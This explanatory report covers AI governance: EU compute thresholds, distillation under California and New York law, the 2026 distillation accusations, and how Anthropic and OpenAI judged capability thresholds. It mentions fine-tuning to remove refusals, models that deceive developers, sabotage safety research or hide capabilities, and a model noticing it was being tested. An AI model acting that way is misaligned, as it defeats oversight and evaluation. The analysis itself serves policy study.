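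Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases its parameters. A second company trains the model further with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a third company then trains the modified model with another 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Each modifier uses less than one third of the original compute, which is 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but together they add 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 60 per cent of the original.

The guidelines do not add the two modifications together. They compare the compute used for "the modification" with that of "the original model", and no clause covers a chain of modifiers. If "the original model" means the version that the third company received, that company's threshold rises to one third of 3.9 × 10^25, or 1.3 × 10^25. On that reading, three companies in a row could each add just under a third of the compute of the version they received, and together more than double the original compute,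 without any of them becoming a provider.

The Commission requires developers to include the compute behind any existing parameters they build on, which would bring the final model's total to 4.8 × 10^25. This total helps determine whether a model poses a systemic risk, but not who is responsible for the model.

The Commission could still argue that the third company's work significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That is the real test, and the Commission calls the one-third figure an "indicative criterion" for it. If a single company had split one large modification into two steps, the Commission would have a good case for treating them as one.

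If the original model's training compute is kept secret from the modifiers and they cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the threshold of one third of that compute with one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Both companies used 9 × 10^24, so both would become providers. A modifier can therefore have duties that it would not have had for the same work if it had known the original total.

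A model can also pass 10^25 FLOP for the first time when another company modifies it. If the original training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The modifier has used only 31 per cent as much compute as the original developer, so it would not normally count as the model's provider. The original developer stayed below 10^25, which leaves it unclear which company would have to notify the Commission.

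Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than one third of the compute used to train the original model. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take 6 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^9, or about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of that threshold. A much smaller dataset can be enough to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which changes its risk far more than teaching it Finnish with a thousand times the compute.

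The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking". It wanted to spare the many small companies that adapt models, and it expects modifications to use more compute in future. It also argues that the original developer could not reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold would change the model's risks. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is difficult when anyone can download and retrain the model.

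### Why a fixed number ages

The European Commission's 2024 Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, described 10^25 floating-point operations as the threshold that the Act lays down "initially". At the time, only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the threshold. Tech Jacks Solutions' 2026 compliance guide, *EU AI Act Omnibus*, says the number in Epoch's data has more than doubled. These counts are approximate because many companies keep their training compute secret.

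The 10^25 FLOP threshold is now too low to single out the few most advanced models, since dozens exceed it, and too high to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 2^(28/8), or about 11, in the 28 months from August 2024 to December 2026. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start of that period would take about 9 × 10^23 at the end.

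The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suits the first purpose. But the dangers that the Commission wants developers to address include chemical and biological weapons, and a model that can help someone make one is still dangerous after a better model appears. The Commission noted in 2024 that society may adapt, for example by improving its defences. This will happen faster for some dangers than for others.

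V3 and Llama 3.1 show that compute is only a loose guide to ability. V3 took less than a tenth of the compute that Llama did and was well below the European threshold, while Llama was above it. But in DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 90 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, against 74 per cent for Llama.

To justify the 10^23 FLOP threshold, the Commission's guidelines list eight unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and another has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10^23. Their sizes and training data match Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. According to their developers, Phi-3-mini scored about 69 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the Qwen model scored about 53 per cent before fine-tuning. Only the weaker of the two models is above the threshold. This is partly because Alibaba used a great deal of compute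 to make a very small model as good as possible, since small models are cheap to run. Microsoft also trained Phi-3-mini on carefully filtered text and synthetic data.

Reinforcement learning makes total training compute harder to interpret. Even if developers count all the compute used for it, an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model's reasoning much more, or much less, than one used for pretraining. Two models with the same total can therefore have very different abilities.

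Compute used after release causes a bigger problem, because none of it counts towards the model's training total. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14. If the model first works through a million tokens of reasoning, it uses a thousand times as many operations and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. If the developer keeps that reasoning private and trains its next model on it, the operations used to generate the reasoning do count towards the next model's total.

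Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but leaves the Commission to judge when that is. The Commission would also have to decide whether to raise the compute threshold to single out the leading models or lower it to catch small but dangerous ones.

### The argument over compute as a first filter

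Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made one of the fullest cases against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She thought current thresholds were likely to fail. Cohere specialised in fairly small models, so it had an interest in this debate, but the comparisons above support her point about compute and risk.

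Defenders of compute thresholds do not dispute that compute is a poor measure of danger. The European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It prefers compute for now because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The European procedure largely follows Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter, since a developer can rebut the presumption with evidence about what the model can do.

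This defence works better for models above the threshold than for models below it. The developer of a harmless model above 10^25 has a strong incentive to point out the mistake. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the Commission or its scientific panel has to find it and make the case for designation, because the developer has no incentive to do so. As training gets more efficient, more of the models worth examining will fall below the threshold.

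A treaty that copied the Act's compute threshold without the procedures around it would be even weaker than the Act. The Commission has legal authority over any company that sells a model in Europe, and it can correct the threshold's mistakes by designating a model below it as a systemic risk or exempting one above it. Under a treaty, rival governments would have to agree on who could designate models below the threshold, and each would expect the other to use that power to target its rival's best laboratory.

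### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and added two prohibitions. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the regulation did not roll back anything already in force, including the rules for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online summary, still gives the training-compute threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations.

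The omnibus removed the Commission's power to give codes of practice for model developers general validity across the EU. Companies can use such a code to show that they comply with the Act, but signing is voluntary. The amending regulation explains that the codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval.

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, evaluate models and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

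The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, has 60 members but as of late July had only recently held its first meeting, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

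The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response.

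That month Pour Demain and other groups asked EU leaders to follow such requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines or removal from the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their open letter, which also points out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the compute figures. To check compute, an inspector would need the company's training logs, and might still find that an honest estimate was 30 per cent out.

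## Distillation in American state AI laws

California and New York set their compute threshold for AI models at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can produce a strong model with far less compute than the threshold. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 therefore had a separate test for distilled models, but the state removed that test in March 2026, before the law took effect. Also in 2026, American companies and security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a very large scale.

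### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a developer uses a stronger model, called the teacher, to train another model, called the student. The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student on the rest.

A developer who owns the teacher can also record the probability it gave to every possible next token. Suppose a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2, while the student gives them 50, 40 and 10. The student's loss on this token is

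loss = −Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student)

= −(0.90 ln 0.50 + 0.08 ln 0.40 + 0.02 ln 0.10) ≈ 0.74

Training lowers the loss towards its minimum of about 0.38, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's. The written answer "Canberra" would not have shown that Sydney is the most likely mistake. Companies that sell access to a model usually return little besides text, so outsiders have to train on written answers. These outsiders especially want the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because it shows how to solve the problem.

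DeepSeek published a well-documented example in January 2025. The teacher model was R1, a reasoning model built on V3. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples, three quarters of them worked solutions to reasoning problems, and used them to train six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. The table gives DeepSeek's own results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils.

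| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 (37 active) | 79.8 |
| Student | 32 | 72.6 |
| Student | 7 | 55.5 |
| Student | 1.5 | 28.9 |
| The same 32-billion model, with reinforcement learning and no teacher | 32 | 47.0 |

If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the 32-billion-parameter student trained on 8 billion tokens:

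6 × (32 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Alibaba had already used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain that model, more than two thousand times as much.

Distillation can take even less compute. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, and raised the model's score on the same exam from 8 to 15 out of 30.

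### Counting the student or counting the teacher

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train in total, under 4 per cent of the American states' threshold. That total would be the same if its teacher, R1, had taken a hundred times as much compute and the student had learned more from it.

Distillation would matter more under an international cap on new training runs. A country that had trained a very large model before the cap could keep using it to train small ones, each below the limit, while a rival without such a model could not.

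Counting the compute that the teacher uses to write its answers, as the European Commission does for private synthetic data, brings the student little closer to the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. R1 performs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so writing 4 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. DeepSeek also generated some answers that it discarded, but even ten times as much compute would leave the student far below the threshold.

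A rule could instead add the compute used to train the teacher, but it would then cover models that nobody worries about. Suppose a shop trains a billion-parameter model to sort customer complaints, using 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, written by a teacher above the threshold. The training takes 3 × 10^16 FLOP, or about 30 seconds on one H100 at full speed. With the teacher's compute added, the shop's model would pass 10^26 FLOP. Nearly every new language model might pass it too, because the web now contains so much text written by AI models.

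A student model also gains only some of its teacher's capabilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that foreign distillers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). DeepSeek's results fit that view, although its largest student models came fairly close to R1 in mathematics.

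Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own research that distillation can help a student gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the teacher's answers contain little about those subjects. The student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress this danger, but the finding is plausible because a student that learns to reason better can apply that skill to any subject.

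### What the state laws count

| Law | Main test for a model | Test for models built from other models |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | over 10^26 operations and $100 million | fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost over $10 million |
| California SB 53 (signed 2025) | over 10^26 operations, including later modifications | none |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | over 10^26 operations and $100 million | distillation from a frontier model, at a cost over $5 million |
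| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | over 10^26 operations | none |

SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Its fine-tuning clause set a high threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which is enough to train a model the size of Llama 3.1 on about 12 trillion tokens, not far short of Meta's whole pretraining run. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a plan to let a state agency set the fine-tuning threshold from 2027. Any such threshold would apply only to someone who changed the covered model's parameters, so a developer could train a different model on the covered model's answers without falling under the clause.

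Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in part that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold but imposes lighter duties, mainly to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

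Because later modifications count toward the threshold, a developer can't avoid it by stopping pretraining at 9 × 10^25 operations, adding 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning and calling them separate projects. On a literal reading, a company that downloads a model above the threshold and fine-tunes it must also count the original run, but a company that trains its own small model on the large one's answers doesn't have to count any of the large model's compute. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 doesn't include the concept of distillation, which New York's law did at the time.

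New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was meant to cover distilled models without covering every small one. According to the National Law Review, the Act as passed counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher was one and its own compute cost more than $5 million. At $2 per H100-hour, with the chips running at 40 per cent of full speed, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for distilled models was less than a twenty-fifth of the ordinary one.

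It would still have missed the cheapest cases. At the same prices, DeepSeek's distillation of the 32-billion-parameter student cost about $2,000, and the *s1* training run cost $14. Even if Alibaba's pretraining counted towards the student's cost, the total would have been about $4.9 million. Whether a model exceeds a dollar limit also depends on the price of chip time. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour, but at $1.75 the cost would have been $4.9 million.

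The definition had other weak points. JD Supra summarises distillation under the act as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities". A student model as large as its teacher would not have counted, and lawyers could have argued over whether a student that matched its teacher in programming but knew less medicine was "similar". Training the teacher also had to have taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Laboratories often keep those figures secret, so a company that distilled a competitor's model might not have known whether that model met the thresholds.

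Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, argued that the $5 million limit was so low that it would cover start-ups. In its example, a company with $30 million in capital spends $5 million on distillation and must then write safety protocols for disasters that kill or injure a hundred people. But the act as passed placed its duties on "large developers", which were companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, more than the start-up in the example could have spent. The $5 million test would mainly have extended the obligations of companies that were already spending heavily to their distilled models, and a newcomer who cheaply distilled a dangerous model would not have been covered.

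Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that they removed both the distillation test and the $100 million cost test for a model. Hochul gave a general reason, writing that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act into line with California's law. They also define a large developer by revenue above $500 million and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports.

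The two states now have a simpler and more uniform threshold, but neither has a test that covers a low-cost model distilled from an expensive one. California officials could revisit this gap, because SB 53 requires them to review its definitions regularly. According to Goodwin (2025), one factor they must consider is how easily an outsider can verify whether a model is covered. That would count against a distillation test, since the evidence is usually in the private records of the two companies involved.

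### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. On 23 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had publicly responded when TechInformed reported the accusation.

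eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic told two senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic published larger totals and described campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic counted over different periods for different companies, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out, so the table also gives a daily average.

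| Company | Exchanges (millions, at least) | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 | May to July | 1,640,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These counts measure traffic, only some of which was training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning it had already collected. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as its own model's, though Anthropic says Moonshot also saved at least some of the answers for training. Still, DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples to train its student models in 2025, so even a small share of this traffic could matter.

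On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, Caixin Global (2026) reports. The agencies called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained by distillation.

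The release dates weaken that last charge. The teacher models SecureWorld lists for DeepSeek include Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all released after DeepSeek's V3 came out in December 2024. DeepSeek could have used them to train later versions, but only the GPT-4 models on the list were available for the $5.6 million training run.

Three weeks later, OpenAI made its own accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort that began in early July to make the company's models reveal their hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

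China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' claims as groundless. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) complained in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models.

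The point about a double standard is partly fair. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, found that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models, whose parameters anyone can download. But using a publicly released model is different from collecting answers through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic and the three agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate method, and object to doing it covertly and without permission.

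Whether a developer permits distillation is a commercial question, however, and an agreement to limit dangerous AI would have to deal with authorised distillation too. A student model that OpenAI trains on its own best model may be as capable as one that a rival trains on stolen answers. American export controls don't cover even unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes, so a company that can't buy the best chips may still obtain some of the capabilities that other companies used those chips to develop.

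### What a finished model can prove

Suppose a treaty required governments to declare every student of a model above some threshold, and one party suspected another of hiding a student. If the student began as a copy of the teacher, inspectors could compare its parameters with the teacher's. If it learned only from the teacher's answers, its parameters need not resemble the teacher's, and inspectors would have to look for traces of the teacher in what the student writes.

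The most obvious trace of distillation is a model giving another model's name when asked what it is. This is weak evidence, as are shared mistakes and recurring phrases, because a model can pick up all of these from chatbot conversations posted online.

A hidden watermark gives stronger evidence. The teacher's owner uses a secret key to divide possible next tokens into two halves, and makes the teacher slightly favour one half. A student that trains on enough of this text acquires the same preference. If a model without the watermark would choose favoured tokens half the time, and the suspect chooses them 5,200 times in 10,000, the result is

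(5,200 − 5,000) ÷ √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4

standard deviations above what chance would give. If the choices are independent, this happens by accident about once in 30,000 tests. Sander and colleagues, in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), detected such traces with high confidence even when only 5 per cent of the student's training text had the watermark.

The owner has to add the watermark before anyone collects the answers, though, and a careful distiller could try to remove it by having another model rewrite them. Someone independent would also have to hold the key, since the accused government would not trust a test that only its accuser could run. Even a clear result would show only that the student had trained on the teacher's text, not how much of the student's ability came from that text or whether the student's developer knew its source. According to Anthropic,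 SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. Another company could buy such a collection without knowing which model had written it.

Public accusations have relied on other evidence. Anthropic identified who was behind the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. These records can identify who asked the questions, but not what they did with the answers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

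A treaty party would also have to connect the company to its government. The American agencies said that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but according to SecureWorld, they presented this as an inference and gave no direct evidence of state direction. A treaty could avoid the question by making each government responsible for the companies on its territory, but it would then also have to include a right to inspect those companies' training data.

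It may be easier to stop distillation by restricting what people can get from the teacher model. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and requires some customers to prove their identity. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that early results showed distillers getting 90 to 99 per cent less data. But these measures work only while the teacher runs on its owner's computers. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run the model themselves and collect as many answers as they like without leaving a record with DeepSeek.

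## Company safety frameworks and who decides that a threshold is crossed

A distilled model can be dangerous even if its training compute is far below every legal limit. Several AI companies avoid this problem in their safety frameworks by using capability thresholds, which a dangerous model can cross regardless of how much compute its developer used. But nobody can determine a model's abilities from its technical specifications, and the company that writes the threshold usually also decides whether its own model has crossed it.

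The frameworks began as voluntary promises. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, although each company still chooses its own thresholds.

### Three companies, three lines

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for models that automate AI research, because such models could make every other danger arrive sooner. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

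| | AI research | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make weapons that could cause a catastrophe | no threshold in the April 2026 version |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | as useful as giving each researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious software flaws |
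| Google DeepMind | has sped up AI progress well beyond historical rates, or could automate any Google team that works on improving AI | helps groups with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Suppose a model lets every researcher at a company do twice as much work. OpenAI might have to treat that model as High, since a good assistant could plausibly have the same effect. The model would meet neither of Anthropic's tests, because the researchers would still have work to do and, as Anthropic points out, doubling their productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Google DeepMind would have to find out whether AI progress had sped up. An agreement that required all three companies to act when a model "automates AI research" would take effect at a different time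 for each.

The biological thresholds are more alike, but they depend on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. It concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed any of these thresholds.

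### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how the model might do harm by pursuing aims of its own, and what the company had done to prevent that.

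Anthropic first ran automated tests. For most of them it had estimated how long a human expert would need to reach a given score.

| Task | Anthropic's line | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a piece of chip software | 300 times faster (about 40 expert hours) | 427 times |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | a score of 12 (about 4 hours) | 21.0 and 22.0 on two versions |
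| Writing a compiler, harder tests passed | 90% (about 40 hours) | 65.8% |
| Fixing difficult software bugs | 50% of 45 | 47% |

The model was above three of the five lines. The result in the first row came from an experimental "scaffold", the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. Anthropic reported that this scaffold more than doubled the speed-up achieved with its standard scaffold, so the standard speed-up must have been less than 214 times, which is below the line. Whether the model crossed that line therefore depended on which scaffold the testers used.

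Anthropic decided that most of these tests could no longer help rule out the threshold, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Two of them said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher in their field, and three said that it probably could after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic then spoke to all five and reported a final count of 0 out of 16, because each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

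Checking odd answers is reasonable, and some of the five had contradicted themselves, for example by also saying that the model could not handle week-long tasks. But following up with the people who answered yes can only lower the count. The same staff estimated that the model raised their own productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100. They thought it still lacked judgement about priorities and could not manage a week of loosely defined work alone.

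In a note of 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised for any model clearly stronger than its predecessor. Publishing the report did much of what Anthropic would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold, so the survey's result mattered less than it might seem.

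Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the decision went against the spirit of the original policy, which he thought would probably have required Anthropic to pause development. Staff know the job better than any outsider, but they also work for the company that would lose out if they said yes. Outside testers could not make up for this conflict of interest. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of the model. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, said it could not reach a formal assessment in the time it had, because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested.

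### When the tests run out

Researchers call a test saturated when models score too close to the top for it to distinguish between strong models. A saturated test can still show that a model has at least a certain ability, but to show that a model is below a threshold, a company needs tasks the model fails.

METR, an independent evaluator, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. Its best estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the uncertainty range reached about 60 hours because the model could already do over 80 per cent of METR's tasks. If a treaty set a threshold at 40 hours, one party could cite the best estimate to argue that the model had not crossed it, while another could cite the top of the range to argue that it might have.

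Harder tests take a lot of skilled labour to develop. If an evaluator added 50 tasks that each take 32 hours and had two specialists try each one for comparison, the specialists would spend 50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours on them. Models may saturate the new tests before the specialists finish.

Trials with human participants avoid some of these problems, but someone still has to interpret the result. In one of Anthropic's biology trials, people using Opus 4.6 did about twice as well as people without it, but experts judged that none of the plans was likely to succeed. The threshold was whether the model could "substantially uplift" a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Doubled performance could count as substantial uplift, or it could mean only twice as many weak plans.

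### Shown to cross, or impossible to rule out

Nobody can now tell whether many models have a given ability. A framework can apply safeguards once somebody shows that a model has crossed the threshold, or it can apply them unless the company shows that the model hasn't. As tests saturate, more models become impossible to classify, and the choice between these two rules matters more than the wording of the threshold.

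A simple cost comparison favours the second rule when a mistake could be disastrous. Let p be the chance that a model has the dangerous ability, L the expected loss if it does and the company adds no safeguards, and c the cost of safeguards that would prevent the loss. They are worth having when

p × L > c, or p > c ÷ L

If the loss would be $1 billion and the safeguards cost $20 million, the company should add them whenever the chance of the loss is above 2 per cent. The staff survey asked whether it was more likely than not that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher, so if all 16 people had put the chance at 30 per cent, the result would still have been 0 out of 16.

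But proving that a model lacks an ability may be impossible. Under a strict version of the second rule, every new model would soon trigger every safeguard, and the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

Companies have sometimes added safeguards without confirming that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. For that step, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep the weaker safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report on its new programming model, said the company was treating the model as High for cybersecurity even though it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. Both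 companies could add the safeguards and still release the model on time. A company would probably be slower to act on doubt alone if that meant holding the model back.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's cautious decision led to the first public accusation under SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported at the release of GPT-5.3-Codex that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced it was the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity. OpenAI added measures against misuse by customers, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities. Its framework also called for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

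The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore possibly the law. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". The two readings were:

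- Midas Project: High cybersecurity ability → misalignment safeguards
- OpenAI: High cybersecurity ability *and* long-range autonomy → misalignment safeguards

Long-range autonomy is the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" this ability in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project responded that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led international tests of independent work.

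OpenAI's reading makes practical sense, because a model that cannot stay on task for long without human help has less opportunity to carry out a plan of its own. But OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report that accompanied the model. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could have clarified the wording before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

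OpenAI also handled doubt differently for the two capabilities. It treated the model as having reached the cybersecurity threshold without definitive evidence that it had, but treated it as falling short on autonomy without a definitive test. Had OpenAI assumed the model was autonomous until somebody showed otherwise, the disputed safeguards would have been required even on its own reading.

Only California's Attorney General can sue under the law, for up to $1 million per violation. Nolan reported that the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public had no ruling on which reading was right. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considered the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law only requires companies to adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it and follow it.

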